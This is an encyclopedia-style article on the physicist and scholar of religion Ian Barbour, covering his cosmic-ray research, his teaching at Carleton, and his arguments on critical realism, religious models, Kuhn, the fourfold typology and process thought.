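# Ian Barbour: his career in physics and religion, his books, and his part in founding the study of science and religion

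## How did a physicist come to teach religion?

Ian Graeme Barbour (5 October 1923 – 24 December 2013) was an American physicist and scholar of religion who taught for 31 years at Carleton College, a small liberal arts college in Northfield, Minnesota. His best-known book, *Issues in Science and Religion* (1966), became the standard text of the field now called science and religion, which studies how the methods, theories and uses of science bear on religious belief, and the reverse. He is also widely known for sorting views on the subject into conflict, independence, dialogue and integration. In 1999 he won the Templeton Prize, a large award for work on religion. According to the prize's announcement, the nominating citation credited the 1966 book with having "literally created the current field of science and religion". His colleague Peter Hess recalled in the National Center for Science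 Education's *An Appreciation of Ian G. Barbour (1923-2013)* that Barbour never made that claim himself.

### Beijing to Chicago

Barbour's parents both taught at Yenching University in Beijing. George Barbour, a Scottish Presbyterian, was a geologist who worked with the group that discovered the early human fossils known as Peking Man. Dorothy Barbour, an American Episcopalian, taught in the department of religious education, according to INTERS's *Science and Religion, Ian Barbour's Legacy* (2023), an online encyclopedia entry. The family was friends with Pierre Teilhard de Chardin, the French Jesuit and fossil-hunter who tried to join evolution to Christian doctrine. The church historian Martin Marty (2014), in *Barbour*, remembered Dorothy Barbour telling stories about Teilhard. Ian Barbour published three essays on Teilhard in the late 1960s.

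The family left China in 1931 and lived in England before settling in the United States. Barbour earned a physics degree at Swarthmore College in Pennsylvania in 1943. John Dart (2014) writes in *Barbour fostered dialogue between religion and science* that Quaker thought influenced him there and that he registered as a conscientious objector. He spent three years in civilian service, putting out forest fires in Oregon and working in a psychiatric hospital in North Carolina, according to the Star Tribune's *Obituary* (2014). He then earned a master's degree at Duke University in 1946 and went to the University of Chicago for his doctorate. There he was a teaching assistant to Enrico Fermi, who had built the first nuclear reactor.

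Barbour refused military service before he worked with Fermi, and he chose physics again afterwards. PBS's obituary, *Physicist Ian Barbour, 90, created dialogue between faith and science*, wrongly describes him as assisting Fermi when the Second World War began in September 1939, when he was fifteen. The error matters a little because it makes him look like a bomb-era physicist whom the war drove out of the laboratory.

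### Cosmic rays on photographic plates

Barbour's research was on cosmic rays, fast particles from space that strike atoms in the atmosphere and produce showers of other particles. These included mesons, which Time described after the war as particles with a mass between the electron's and the proton's, lasting a few millionths of a second. Physicists have since narrowed the term to exclude the muon, the most common of these particles at ground level. Until accelerators could make mesons, physicists had to study the ones produced by cosmic rays, preferably at high altitude, where less air had absorbed the radiation. Barbour's first paper on the subject, written with M. Schein and R. Carr in 1948, reported investigations on Mount McKinley in Alaska.

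A "nuclear plate" is a glass plate coated with a photographic emulsion that records particles instead of light. A charged particle passing through leaves a trail of grains, which looks like a dark line under a microscope once the plate is developed. In a doctoral thesis at McGill University, Adair Morrison (1948) described sending such plates across the Atlantic by aircraft, so that they spent more than 200 hours above 10,000 feet. Some of the meson tracks he found ended in the break-up of an atomic nucleus.

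The track alone gives a direction and a length. A magnet adds the momentum. A charged particle moving at right angles to a magnetic field follows an arc of a circle, and the greater its momentum, the wider the circle. For a particle carrying one unit of charge the relation is

p = 0.3 × B × r

with the momentum p in GeV/c (the particle physicist's unit), the field B in tesla and the radius r in metres. Carl Anderson had measured cosmic-ray energies in the early 1930s with a cloud chamber, a vessel of vapour in which particles leave visible trails, in a field of 17,000 gauss, or 1.7 tesla, as Adams (1948) recounts. In that field a particle of 1 GeV/c follows a circle about two metres in radius, and a slow one of 0.1 GeV/c a circle of about twenty centimetres. The direction of the bend also shows whether the charge is positive or negative. Momentum together with the distance the particle travels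 before it stops gives its mass.

This is much harder in an emulsion than in a cloud chamber. Over one millimetre of track, the slow particle's arc departs from a straight line by less than a thousandth of a millimetre, and collisions with atoms make it wander by more than that. In *Determination of the Masses of Charged Particles Observed in the Photographic Plate*, Goldschmidt-Clermont, King and colleagues (1948) used this scattering to estimate masses from the tracks of 40 protons and 160 mesons. Most of the mesons came out at around 200 times the mass of the electron, but the values varied widely. A magnet offered a separate way to measure mass.

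Barbour wrote his thesis on this problem. The thesis and his eight-page paper in the *Physical Review* in 1950 have the same title, "Magnetic Deflection of Cosmic-Ray Mesons Using Nuclear Plates". According to the bibliography *Publications by Ian G. Barbour* (1996), in 1949 he published a one-page report, also under that title, and a note on an apparatus for handling the plates.

Sources disagree on when he received the doctorate. The Templeton Prize and Dart give 1949; INTERS gives 1950, citing Barbour's memoir, *A Personal Odyssey* (2017). The biography on the Gifford Lectures' *Ian G. Barbour* page gives 1950 for the degree but 1949 for when he finished it and took his first job. The most likely explanation is that he completed the work in 1949 and the university dated the degree 1950.

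Barbour continued to publish in physics after he took up theology. In 1954, while he was at divinity school, the *Physical Review* published his study of cosmic-ray "stars" produced in metal foils. A star is the spray of tracks left by particles from a shattered nucleus. In 1964, eight years after his divinity degree, he published 26 pages of readings from a neutron monitor in Northfield, which counts the neutrons that cosmic rays knock loose. The readings appeared in the annals of the International Geophysical Year, a worldwide programme of measurement in 1957–58.

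### Kalamazoo, Yale and Carleton

Barbour joined the physics department of Kalamazoo College in Michigan in 1949 and became its chair two years later. There he grew more and more drawn to the ethical and theological side of scientific discovery, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Ian Barbour dies at 90; academic who bridged science-religion divide*. His publications support this account. In March 1953, before he went to Yale, he wrote in the *Christian Century*, a Protestant magazine, about the Faculty Christian Fellowship, an association of college teachers.

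That year a Ford Foundation fellowship paid for a sabbatical at Yale Divinity School, where he studied theology, ethics and philosophy. He stayed for two years instead of one, as Norman Thomas (2017) recalls in *In Remembrance*. He also did summer work at Union Theological Seminary in New York, according to Saint John's University's *Ian Barbour to Receive Colman Barry Award* (1999). He was already teaching at Carleton by the time Yale awarded him the degree in 1956. Barbour later said the whole enterprise began as "an attempt to fit together two halves of my own life".

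Congregationalists founded Carleton College in 1866, and in 1950 its catalogue still committed it to "the development of a Christian view of life", according to the college's *A Brief History of Religious and Spiritual Life at Carleton* (2020). Students had to attend Sunday services until 1964. Laurence Gould, the first president from outside the clergy, arrived in 1945 and appointed Philip Phenix as chaplain the next year. Phenix ran the compulsory services more like lectures than devotions. As religion became less pervasive on campus, the college looked for more deliberate ways to provide for it, including teaching it as an academic subject. A physicist with a divinity degree fitted that plan well, and Barbour came in 1955 to teach physics and religion in separate classes.

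It is less clear when the religion department began and who founded it. Carleton College's *Our History* dates the founding to nine years after the first chaplain's appointment, or 1955, and the college's *Religion Department 50th Anniversary* shows that the department celebrated its half-century as 1955–2005. The Los Angeles Times says Barbour founded it in 1960. A speaker's note, Carleton College's *Four Ways of Relating Science and Religion* (2011), also names him as founder and says he was teaching half time in physics when he founded it. Thomas says he chaired a new department from 1955, while the Gifford Lectures biography puts his chairmanship in the 1960s.

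Barbour probably came to teach religion in two steps. He began in 1955 under a joint appointment, and moved to it full time in 1960, when the college gave religion its own department. The anniversary counts from 1955, while the Los Angeles Times counts from 1960. It is fair to call him the founder if that means he built up the department, but the college had its own policy on religion before he came.

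In the 1970s Barbour and a political scientist, probably Norman Vig, also started an interdisciplinary program at Carleton in science, technology and public policy, later renamed Environment and Technology Studies. Its courses dealt with the social and environmental consequences of technologies. *The Poligon* (2003), Carleton's political science newsletter, credits Vig with helping to develop the program's forerunner but dates it to the 1980s, while most accounts of Barbour's career date it to the 1970s. In 1981 the college gave Barbour a named chair in science, technology and society, which he held until he retired in 1986.

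### The debate in the 1950s

When Barbour was a student, the best-known account of science and religion held that the two were at war. John William Draper's *History of the Conflict between Religion and Science* (1874) and Andrew Dickson White's *A History of the Warfare of Science with Theology in Christendom* (1896) described a series of clashes in which churches resisted discoveries and lost. Historians have since largely abandoned this account, but it was popular, and White's book was translated into five other languages. Many American Protestant churches had also split by the time of the Scopes trial of 1925, in which Tennessee prosecuted a teacher for teaching evolution. Modernists revised doctrine in the light of modern knowledge, and fundamentalists resisted them. *The Legacy of Ian G. Barbour in Theology and Science* (2025) presents this split as the setting in which Barbour came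 of age.

In the seminaries, Barbour met a different view. Neo-orthodoxy, the Protestant movement that grew from the work of the Swiss theologian Karl Barth, based theology on revelation, God's own disclosure in scripture and in Christ, and kept it apart from science. Unlike fundamentalists, its theologians accepted critical scholarship on the Bible, and they had no quarrel with evolution because they thought biology and theology answered different questions. INTERS names Yale Divinity School and Union Theological Seminary, the two schools where Barbour trained, among the places where the movement took shape in America in the 1930s. So he learned his theology from a tradition that had a ready answer to Draper and White, but that answer left a physicist and a theologian with nothing to discuss.

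Neo-orthodoxy also rejected natural theology, which argues for God's existence from features of the natural world. Examples include Thomas Aquinas's arguments from motion and causation, and the argument that the order of nature shows the work of a designer. Barbour wrote in 1966 that there was "little interest today in looking to nature for support for religious beliefs". According to INTERS, Barth's influence at Yale probably explains why Barbour never tried to revive natural theology. He also objected that even a successful argument of this kind would lead only to the God of deism, a creator who starts the world and then leaves it alone.

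Yet Barbour did not accept the separation either. He proposed what he called a theology of nature, which starts from a religious tradition, as neo-orthodoxy does, but reformulates some of that tradition's doctrines in the light of science. In a talk quoted in NCSE's *Ian Barbour dies*, he said that the tradition itself starts from the religious experience of a community. Believers then use science to revise what they say about matters such as creation or human nature.

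Other people were already connecting science and religion. Robert John Russell, a physicist and theologian inspired by Barbour's work, said in 1999 that forty years earlier few scientists had tolerated religion and few theologians had cared about science, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Seeking Common Ground*. That may be right about the general mood, but the exceptions were not obscure. Karl Heim, a Lutheran theologian at Tübingen, had argued that modern physics had done away with the absolutes on which materialism rested; Barbour published an essay on him in 1956. Charles Coulson, a British theoretical chemist and Methodist preacher, warned in *Science and Christian Belief* (1955) against using God to fill the gaps in scientific explanation, since science tends to close them. Barbour later made the same point against intelligent design. The Anglican theologian Eric Mascall, who had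 trained in mathematics, published *Christian Theology and Natural Science* in 1956. At Yale, the physicist Henry Margenau was trying to bring the two cultures together.

William Pollard, a nuclear physicist at Oak Ridge and an Episcopal priest, had a career even more like Barbour's. His *Chance and Providence* (1958) proposed that when physics gives only the probabilities of several possible outcomes, God decides which one happens. Three years earlier, Barbour's article "Indeterminacy and Freedom: A Reappraisal", in *Philosophy of Science*, had considered what the same indeterminacy might have to do with freedom.

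Ralph Burhoe, the astronomer Harlow Shapley and others set up the Institute on Religion in an Age of Science in 1954, and it held summer conferences on an island off New Hampshire. Burhoe went on to edit *Zygon*, the field's first lasting journal, from 1966, and Barbour wrote for its first issue. In essays of 1957, Barbour had asked what physics could contribute to theology and whether the physical sciences had religious perspectives. In 1960 he contributed "The Methods of Science and Religion" to Shapley's collection *Science Ponders Religion*, and he went on to develop the comparison of methods at length, more than any particular finding in physics.

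## What did he argue in his books of 1966 and 1974?

*Issues in Science and Religion* is a 470-page textbook. Barbour begins with the history, from Galileo and Newton through Darwin to the theologians of his own day. He then compares the methods of science with those of history and religion, and ends with issues such as indeterminacy in physics, evolution, and how God might act in nature.

The book's central argument is in its middle part, in a chapter called *The Methods of Science*. Barbour thought that, for many people, the challenge to religious belief now came from the assumption that scientific method is the only way to gain knowledge, rather than from any particular scientific finding. He therefore set out to describe that method accurately before comparing it with anything else.

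### How science works, according to Barbour

Barbour began by arguing that all scientific data are "theory-laden", a term he took from the philosopher Norwood Russell Hanson. Scientists choose what to measure and describe the results in concepts they already have. Galileo, for example, saw a swinging pendulum as a body that almost repeats its motion indefinitely, while earlier observers had seen a falling body, held back by its string, that slowly comes to rest.

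Theories go further beyond the data than laws do. Boyle's law states that, at a fixed temperature, halving the volume of a gas doubles its pressure. The kinetic theory explains the law by treating a gas as colliding particles, and it also led physicists to discoveries about viscosity and the conduction of heat. They could not have made those discoveries from a table of pressures and volumes without someone first imagining the particles.

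No experiment tests a theory in isolation, because a prediction always depends on other assumptions too. If the prediction fails, the theory or at least one of those assumptions is false, but the experiment does not show which. Scientists often set aside an awkward result until someone offers a better theory. Barbour listed three kinds of criteria for choosing between theories: agreement with observation; consistency, coherence and simplicity among the concepts; and comprehensiveness, which includes the power to suggest new research. When these criteria conflict, scientists have to use judgment.

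He also held that science aims at understanding more than at prediction. The Babylonians forecast astronomical events from tables worked out by trial and error, with no theory of why they worked. A crystal ball that foretold everything would be useful without explaining anything. Barbour needed this point for his later comparison of science and religion. If prediction were the whole purpose of science, coherence would be only a convenience, and religion, which makes few testable predictions, would have little in common with science.

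### Critical realism and its rivals

Barbour defended critical realism, the view that theories refer to a real world but that their descriptions of it are partial, symbolic and open to revision. He reached this view by rejecting four alternatives.

Barbour thought atomic physics had ruled out naive realism, the view that a theory is an exact copy of nature. Physicists picture an electron as a wave in some experiments and as a particle in others, and have no consistent picture of what it is like in itself.

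At the other extreme, positivists such as Ernst Mach and Karl Pearson held that a theory summarises observations and that "atom" is a convenient label. Some positivists tried to translate every statement about atoms into statements about sensations or laboratory operations, but they never finished. Barbour objected that they were looking for uninterpreted data, which do not exist, and that a mere summary could not have led physicists from pressure to viscosity.

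Barbour thought instrumentalism was probably the most common view among philosophers of the time. It treats theories as tools, which can be useful or useless but not true or false. He replied that instrumentalists seldom explain why some theories work and others fail. They also have no reason to object to two contradictory theories if both are useful, whereas scientists try to remove the contradiction. Physicists today, for example, use both general relativity and quantum theory but regard the conflict between them as a problem to solve.

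Idealists hold that the mind supplies the structure scientists find in nature. The astronomer Arthur Eddington tried to derive the constants of physics by reasoning alone, but critics found that he had relied on experimental results without acknowledging it. The physicist Henry Margenau gave experiments a role in testing theories, but he held that reality itself changes as scientists revise their concepts. In his view, the neutron did not exist before physicists "invented" it in 1932.

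Barbour answered that our concepts change but physical reality does not. If Margenau were right, he argued, it would be unclear why observations agree with some concepts and not with others. The neutron illustrates the problem. Chemists knew in the nineteenth century that a helium atom weighs about four times as much as a hydrogen atom, and two neutrons account for about half of that weight. If the neutron had come into existence only in 1932, it could not have affected their measurements. INTERS reports that Barbour found this kind of idealism "utterly absurd", but that makes him sound more hostile than he was. In *The Methods of Science* he borrows repeatedly from Margenau, including the idea that scientists test whole networks of concepts together.

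Barbour's case for realism rests partly on how scientists talk. Palaeontologists treat dinosaurs as animals that once lived, not as useful fictions for organising fossils. Barbour saw no point at which things stop being real as they get smaller, from an amoeba to a virus, a molecule and an electron. He also argued that some concepts fit observations better than others only because events have a pattern of their own.

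The appeal to how scientists talk is weak, since Barbour conceded that most of them give little thought to philosophy. The argument from success is better, but one of his own examples counts against it. Physicists developed the wave theory of light by analogy with sound. Because sound needs a medium, they looked for an "ether" that carried light, but there was none. Barbour concluded that they had taken the analogy too literally. But the ether had made light intelligible to some of the best physicists of the nineteenth century, and he held that the real is the intelligible, not the observable. A critical realist therefore needs a way to tell which parts of a successful theory to believe, and Barbour's criteria give only rough guidance.

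### Models of a gas and of God

In *Myths, Models and Paradigms* (1974), Barbour extended the argument to religion. He defined a model as a systematic analogy between something familiar and something less well understood. The kinetic theory, for example, models gas molecules as billiard balls. Like the balls, molecules have mass and rebound from one another, but they need not have colour. Other resemblances are uncertain at first, and the philosopher Mary Hesse argued that these are often the ones that suggest new hypotheses.

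If the balls have no size and exert no forces on one another, the model leads to Boyle's law:

P × V = constant

where P is the pressure and V the volume. Molecules confined to half the space strike the walls twice as often, so the pressure doubles. Real gases depart from this at high pressure. Physicists could have dropped the model, but they gave the balls a size and let them attract one another. The result was van der Waals' equation, which for one mole of gas is

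(P + a/V²)(V − b) = RT

where T is the temperature and R a constant. The term b allows for the space the molecules take up, and a for their attraction. When V is large both corrections become negligible, and the equation gives Boyle's law again.

In the book's fourth chapter, *Models in Religion*, Barbour compared scientific models with models of God. Nobody can picture God or a gas molecule. Biblical writers described God as a king, a judge, a shepherd, a husband and a father, and these images together form a model of God as a person. The Hebrew prophets used this model to interpret Israel's history as the working out of a covenant, similar to agreements familiar in the ancient world. Believers extend the model to their own lives, for instance when someone who has felt guilt and then forgiveness understands this as an encounter with the same God. Barbour compared this to how scientists use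 a model of molecules to interpret new observations.

The likeness is real but limited. Van der Waals extended the billiard-ball model of a gas and got numbers that anyone could check against a pressure gauge. Extending the model of a personal God to a new experience gives an interpretation of that experience, and someone who prefers a different interpretation has not made a measurement error.

Barbour said that people should take religious models "seriously but not literally". He was arguing against Richard Braithwaite, a British philosopher who treated stories about God as useful fictions that help people keep to a moral policy. Braithwaite pointed to *The Pilgrim's Progress*, John Bunyan's allegory of the Christian life, which influenced many readers who knew it was fiction. Barbour replied that it influenced them because they believed it faithfully represented what the Bible said about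 God and the world. He added that it would be unreasonable to adopt a way of life without believing that the universe is the kind of place where that way of life makes sense. His argument explains well why believers care about truth, but it gives no reason to think their beliefs are true.

### What he took from Kuhn

Thomas Kuhn, a historian of science, argued in *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions* (1962) that scientists learn their trade from standard examples of past work, such as Newton's mechanics. He called these examples paradigms, and a scientific community learns from them which questions to ask and what counts as an answer. Kuhn compared a change of paradigm to a conversion, because logic and experiment alone cannot force it. Barbour had already objected in 1966 that Kuhn made such changes look too arbitrary, since most of the data and many of the methods survive a revolution.

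In *Paradigms in Religion*, Barbour applied the idea of a paradigm to religious traditions. He argued that events in the lives of Moses, the Buddha and Christ shape religious communities somewhat as Newton's work shaped classical physics. He also argued that commitment is not unique to religion. Scientists hold on to a tradition through a good deal of contrary evidence, and they are often right to, because they need time to find out what it can do.

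He used this to answer Antony Flew, a British philosopher who in 1955 had challenged believers to say what would disprove God's love or existence. Flew suspected that they would qualify their claims until nothing could count against them. Barbour thought the demand unreasonable, because nobody can say in advance what experiment would decisively refute a comprehensive scientific theory either. But he still wanted religion to answer to evidence, unlike the philosopher D. Z. Phillips, who exempted it by treating it as a language with its own rules. Barbour held that evidence builds up, and that in the long run people can and should give up a set of beliefs for a better alternative.

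He even said that belief in God would be unreasonable if people had no experiences of awe, mystical union or reconciliation, if there were no key historical events to interpret, and if the world lacked order and creativity. This test is very easy to pass. Flew could have agreed that people have such experiences, since the dispute is about what causes them.

Barbour found three "subjective" and three "objective" features in both fields. They pair off as follows:

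| | Subjective feature | Objective feature | How religion differs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data | Interpretation influences what people observe | Opponents share some data | Experience is more private, and beliefs shape it more |
| Testing | Comprehensive theories resist falsification | Evidence for and against them accumulates | There are no precise low-level laws to test |
| Choice | No rules settle the choice of paradigm | Some criteria do not depend on a paradigm | People weigh the criteria more variously, and consensus seems unattainable |

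Barbour said that religion is more subjective than science in all three respects, but only by degree. His own account of scientific laws makes that hard to accept. Supporters of rival theories can agree on a law such as Boyle's, and such laws often survive a scientific revolution. He admitted that religion has no such laws, since a claim like "Sincere prayer will be answered" is too vague to test, and having none is more than a difference of degree. The comparison is still useful because it shows that interpretation and commitment do not by themselves disqualify religious belief, though it leaves open whether the evidence supports such belief.

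Unlike science, religion also expresses worship and gratitude and asks for a commitment of the whole person. Barbour drew practical lessons from this in the book's last chapter, *Conclusions*. Seminaries had often taught one religion as the literal truth, and secular universities had often explained religion away as a product of psychology or society. He wanted religion departments to do neither. He argued that no tradition can claim the final word, since no model is a picture of God, but that people from different traditions can still give one another reasons for their beliefs.

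### Did he coin "critical realism"?

Barbour used the phrase "critical realism" in 1966, both in *Issues* and in a short article for the new journal *Zygon*. In the article, *Commentary on Theological Resources from the Physical Sciences*, he says he ends up "where Northrop does, with a kind of critical realism", referring to the Yale philosopher F. S. C. Northrop. He was therefore not presenting the position as his own. Some writers have nonetheless credited him with the phrase. Arthur Peacocke, a British biochemist and Anglican priest, attributed it to the 1974 book, according to Counterbalance, a website on science and religion.

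The phrase "critical realism" was in use long before Barbour adopted it. The American philosopher Roy Wood Sellars used it as the title of a 1916 book, which was chiefly about how people perceive physical objects. INTERS also lists the Catholic thinkers Jacques Maritain and Bernard Lonergan among those who used the term, often with very different meanings, and cites a survey of the variants by Andreas Losch, *On the Origins of Critical Realism* (2009).

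Barbour used critical realism in a new way. Russell, in *Ian Barbour's Methodology in Science and Religion*, describes how he combined arguments about knowledge, language and method from different philosophers and applied them to both science and religion. Many philosophers of science who defend such a view call it "scientific realism". Barbour's term, "critical realism", prevailed in the study of science and religion because later writers in that field adopted his whole set of arguments.

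### Two objections

In 1994 the American Academy of Religion held a symposium in Chicago on Barbour's Gifford Lectures, in which he had restated these views. *Zygon* published the papers in March 1996. Nancey Murphy (1996), a philosopher at Fuller Theological Seminary, objected in *Ian Barbour on Religion and the Methods of Science* that Barbour was comparing things of different kinds. She argued that the counterpart of a scientific theory is theology, the academic discipline, not religion as a whole. In her view, a religion is a way of life, so its proper counterpart is something as large as Newtonian science together with the psychology, ethics and politics it inspired.

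For theology, Murphy preferred the work of Imre Lakatos, a philosopher of science who described a research programme as a core idea surrounded by auxiliary hypotheses that researchers may revise. A school of theology has roughly that structure. Murphy said that if Barbour had compared theology with a research programme, he would not have needed to explain at such length how religion differs from science. Worship and salvation are not theoretical, so they have no counterpart in a theory.

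Simmons (1996), in *Guest Editor's Introduction*, summarises a paper by Sallie McFague, a theologian who had also written about models of God. McFague used feminist criticism of objectivity to argue that Barbour should take more seriously how gender and social position affect thought, including scientific thought. She doubted that anyone could reach a unified view of the world from modern Western assumptions alone.

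Barbour replied in the same issue. *Publications by Ian G. Barbour* lists this reply at pages 101–110 and his reply to critics of the second volume of lectures at pages 51–65. These page ranges are almost certainly swapped, because Russell's *Religion and the Theories of Science* (1996), a paper on the first volume, ends on page 41, and the papers on the second volume come later in the issue.

In *Zygon's Dual Mission*, an article published shortly after his death, Barbour (2014) distinguished religion, which includes myths, rituals and institutions, from theology, which concerns only beliefs. He thereby conceded Murphy's distinction, but this did not oblige him to adopt her comparison. He had argued in 1974 that religious beliefs interpret the experience of a worshipping community, and studying theology alone would leave out most of that experience. Murphy is right about what corresponds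 to a theory, and Barbour had a good reason to consider the rest of religion too, since it supplies the data.

On gender and social position, he had called studies of the social influences on science a "valuable corrective" in the lectures, but said that some scholars doing this work underestimated how far data constrain theories. In the posthumous article he accepted that feminists had found gender bias in studies of human health and primate behaviour, and added that most scientists expect testing to correct such biases eventually. This only partly answers McFague, because testing corrects a biased hypothesis only once someone proposes a rival, and who can propose one depends on who gets to do science.

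### How much influence did the books have?

Much of the evidence comes from people who worked with Barbour or admired him. Russell read *Issues* as an undergraduate at Stanford and later called it a "turning point". He adopted critical realism from it and later held a professorship named after Barbour. In 2004, according to INTERS, the physicist and Anglican priest John Polkinghorne called the book's publication "a seminal event". He too adopted critical realism, though he rejected much of Barbour's process thought. Peacocke wrote in 1971 that Barbour had "magisterially surveyed" the issues. His remark carries more weight than most because he made it only five years after publication, to send his own readers to the book.

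Murphy called Barbour one of the founders of the field because, whatever topic she took up, she first had to check what he had already written. Simmons, who read Barbour as a college student in 1968, called him "quite literally, a founder". Both were speaking at an event in his honour, or introducing it. The stronger claim that the book created the field comes from the Templeton Prize's organisers, writing about their own winner. Such testimony is good evidence of how the book influenced the people who give it, but it cannot show that there would have been no field without him.

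Independent evidence is more limited but still substantial, and it shows that the books reached physicists, philosophers and theologians in several countries. G. D. Yarnold's nine-page review of the 1966 book, *Issues in Science and Religion. Ian G. Barbour* (1968), appeared in *The Journal of Religion*, and Eric Mascall and the *American Journal of Physics* also reviewed the book. A London edition appeared in 1968, a paperback and a Spanish translation in 1971, and a Chinese translation in 1993. The 1974 book, *Myths, Models and Paradigms*, was nominated for a National Book Award, although its online edition wrongly states that it won. The philosopher William Rottschaefer presented papers on the two books at philosophical and religious conferences in 1981 and 1982, before publishing his 1985 article.

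The launch of the journal *Zygon* suggests that Barbour was part of a wider movement. Its first issue came out in March 1966, the year Barbour published *Issues*, so the book is very unlikely to have led to the journal's founding. *Zygon* grew out of Ralph Burhoe's circle and its summer conferences. Barbour recalled that he sat on the journal's first editorial advisory board and wrote for fourteen of its issues.

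## What did the Gifford Lectures add?

The Gifford Lectures are public lectures at the Scottish universities of Aberdeen, Edinburgh, Glasgow and St Andrews. Adam Gifford, a judge who died in 1887, left money for lectures on natural theology, but the universities have let speakers interpret the subject broadly. Whitehead presented his process philosophy in the series at Edinburgh in 1927–28. Karl Barth, who rejected natural theology altogether, lectured at Aberdeen ten years later.

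Barbour gave two series of Gifford Lectures at Aberdeen. He published the lectures of 1989–90 as *Religion in an Age of Science* (1990) and those of 1990–91 as *Ethics in an Age of Technology* (1993). The American Academy of Religion gave them its award for excellence in 1993, according to *Guest Editor's Introduction*.

The 1990 book updates his earlier arguments about method and adds the fourfold typology. He expanded it into *Religion and Science* (1997), with three chapters of history, and rewrote the material for a wider audience in *When Science Meets Religion* (2000), which applies the four types to one science after another. *Nature, Human Nature, and God* (2002) is shorter and deals mainly with evolution, genetics and neuroscience.

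### Four views of the Big Bang

In 1966 Barbour sorted modern views into contrasts between science and theology, parallels between them, and derivations of theology from science, with no category for conflict. In *Taking Science Seriously Without Scientism* (2008), he admitted this was a mistake. He had thought creationism was no longer a major force more than forty years after the Scopes trial. But in 1981 Arkansas passed a law requiring schools to give creationism equal time with evolution, though a federal court overturned it the next year. By the time he wrote the lectures, he thought conflict was more widespread than in 1966 and independence had fewer defenders.

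The Big Bang shows how the four types differ. In 1929 the astronomer Edwin Hubble found that distant galaxies are moving away from us at speeds proportional to their distance:

v = H × d

where v is the speed, d the distance and H a constant. If the speeds had never changed, a galaxy would have taken a time d/v to get where it is now. That equals 1/H, which is the same for every galaxy, so they would all have started out together. With modern measurements of H, the time comes to about 14 billion years. In 1965 Arno Penzias and Robert Wilson found the faint microwave radiation left over from the hot early universe. Physicists can reconstruct much of what happened after the first fraction of a second, but as Barbour, in *Astronomy and Creation*, explained, their laws do not apply at time zero itself.

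In *Ways of Relating Science and Religion*, Barbour placed two opposing camps, scientific materialism and biblical literalism, in the category of conflict. The astronomer Carl Sagan told television viewers that the cosmos is all there is, and that it is either eternal or has an unknowable source. Creationists held that God made the world within the last few thousand years, which rules out the Big Bang. Both camps treated Genesis and astronomy as rival literal accounts of the same events, so people had to choose between them. Barbour replied that Sagan was presenting a philosophy as if astronomers had discovered it, and that creationists were looking for science in a text not meant to provide it.

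Supporters of independence avoid the choice by separating the two subjects, either by their methods or by their languages. The theologian Langdon Gilkey, who testified against the Arkansas law, separated them mainly by method. He said science explains public, repeatable data, while religion deals with meaning and ultimate origin. In his view, the doctrine of creation means that the world is good, orderly and dependent on God at every moment, and no measurement of the universe's age affects that. Philosophers influenced by Ludwig Wittgenstein separated the languages instead. In their view, an astronomer reporting the speed of a galaxy and a congregation reciting Genesis use words for different purposes. Barbour told Publishers Weekly (2000) that independence was "a good beginning", but he thought two languages about the same world could not stay unrelated.

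Dialogue covers questions at the boundary of science and parallels between the methods of science and religion. Astronomers can trace the universe back to its initial conditions, but the theologian Thomas Torrance argued that they then face the question of why those conditions held and not others. The Catholic philosopher Ernan McMullin was more careful, and rejected Pope Pius XII's view that the Big Bang supports the idea of creation in time. He argued that neither the theory nor the doctrine supports the other, since the present expansion might follow an earlier contraction. He wanted theologians to look for "consonance", a loose fit that they would revise as science changed.

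The history of cosmology also illustrates a parallel between the methods of science and religion. Fred Hoyle defended the steady state theory, in which the universe has no beginning and new hydrogen keeps appearing, long after most of his colleagues had given it up. Barbour thought Hoyle did so partly because infinite time suited his atheism. Wider beliefs can affect which theory a scientist prefers, as they do in religion, though in this case the evidence eventually settled the matter for most astronomers.

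Integration means that science affects the content of theology. Barbour divided it into natural theology, theology of nature and systematic synthesis. Natural theologians cite the "fine-tuning" of the universe as evidence of design. Stephen Hawking calculated that if the universe had been expanding even one part in 10¹⁷ more slowly one second after the Big Bang, it would have collapsed before reaching its present size. The philosopher John Leslie defended the design argument but noted that there might instead be many universes, in which case we would naturally find ourselves in one that permits life. Barbour added that a deeper physical theory might explain the fine-tuned values. Many cosmologists now think that inflation, a very brief burst of rapid expansion, would explain Hawking's example.

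In 2008 Barbour still thought that God's purpose explained fine-tuning as plausibly as the existence of many universes did. He also said that if physicists confirmed that there were many universes, God could fulfil his purposes through them. That protects the belief in God's purpose from refutation, but it also means that fine-tuning was never an important reason for holding it.

A theology of nature instead uses cosmology to revise a doctrine that believers already hold. Barbour pointed out that the Bible describes God as still creating, as in Psalm 104, where God renews "the face of the ground". Christians had usually given this theme less attention than the original creation. Barbour thought theologians should give it more, since science describes a universe in which atoms, galaxies, planets and life appeared at different times. He thought it mattered little whether time had a beginning.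 Thomas Aquinas had accepted a beginning because scripture taught it, but argued that a universe without one would need God just as much.

A systematic synthesis goes further and describes God and nature in one set of philosophical concepts. Barbour's main example was process thought.

The typology first appeared in 1988, in a volume from a Vatican Observatory conference. That version divided integration into "doctrinal reformulation" and systematic synthesis. According to Counterbalance's *Typologies ('Ways of Relating Science and Religion')* and its notes, in 1990 Barbour moved the main examples of doctrinal reformulation to theology of nature and separated them from natural theology. Barbour himself favoured a theology of nature combined with "a cautious use of process philosophy", and favoured dialogue on questions of method.

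### A God who persuades

In process thought, the basic units of reality are events, and lasting objects are series of events. Three things shape each event: the events before it, the possibilities open to it, and its own response. When someone is deciding whether to forgive a friend, the quarrel and the person's habits limit what is likely, but forgiveness is still possible, and the decision is the person's own. Process thinkers hold that God acts in such an event by presenting possibilities and drawing the person towards the better ones.

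Process thinkers apply the same description to all of nature. They think even simpler things, which make no conscious choices, have a rudimentary responsiveness. This is the most speculative part of the theory. They argue that human beings are continuous with the rest of nature, so human experience is a clue to what other beings are like from within. But someone could accept the continuity and still think experience first appeared with nervous systems.

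In process thought, God influences every event but is never the only cause of any, and so cannot force an outcome. Process thinkers therefore reject omnipotence. This helps with the problem of evil, because God does not permit suffering that he could have prevented. It also makes room for chance and human freedom, and it avoids limiting God's action to what science cannot explain. Charles Hartshorne, a philosopher who developed Whitehead's ideas, added that God's purpose and character stay the same while God's experience changes in response to the world.

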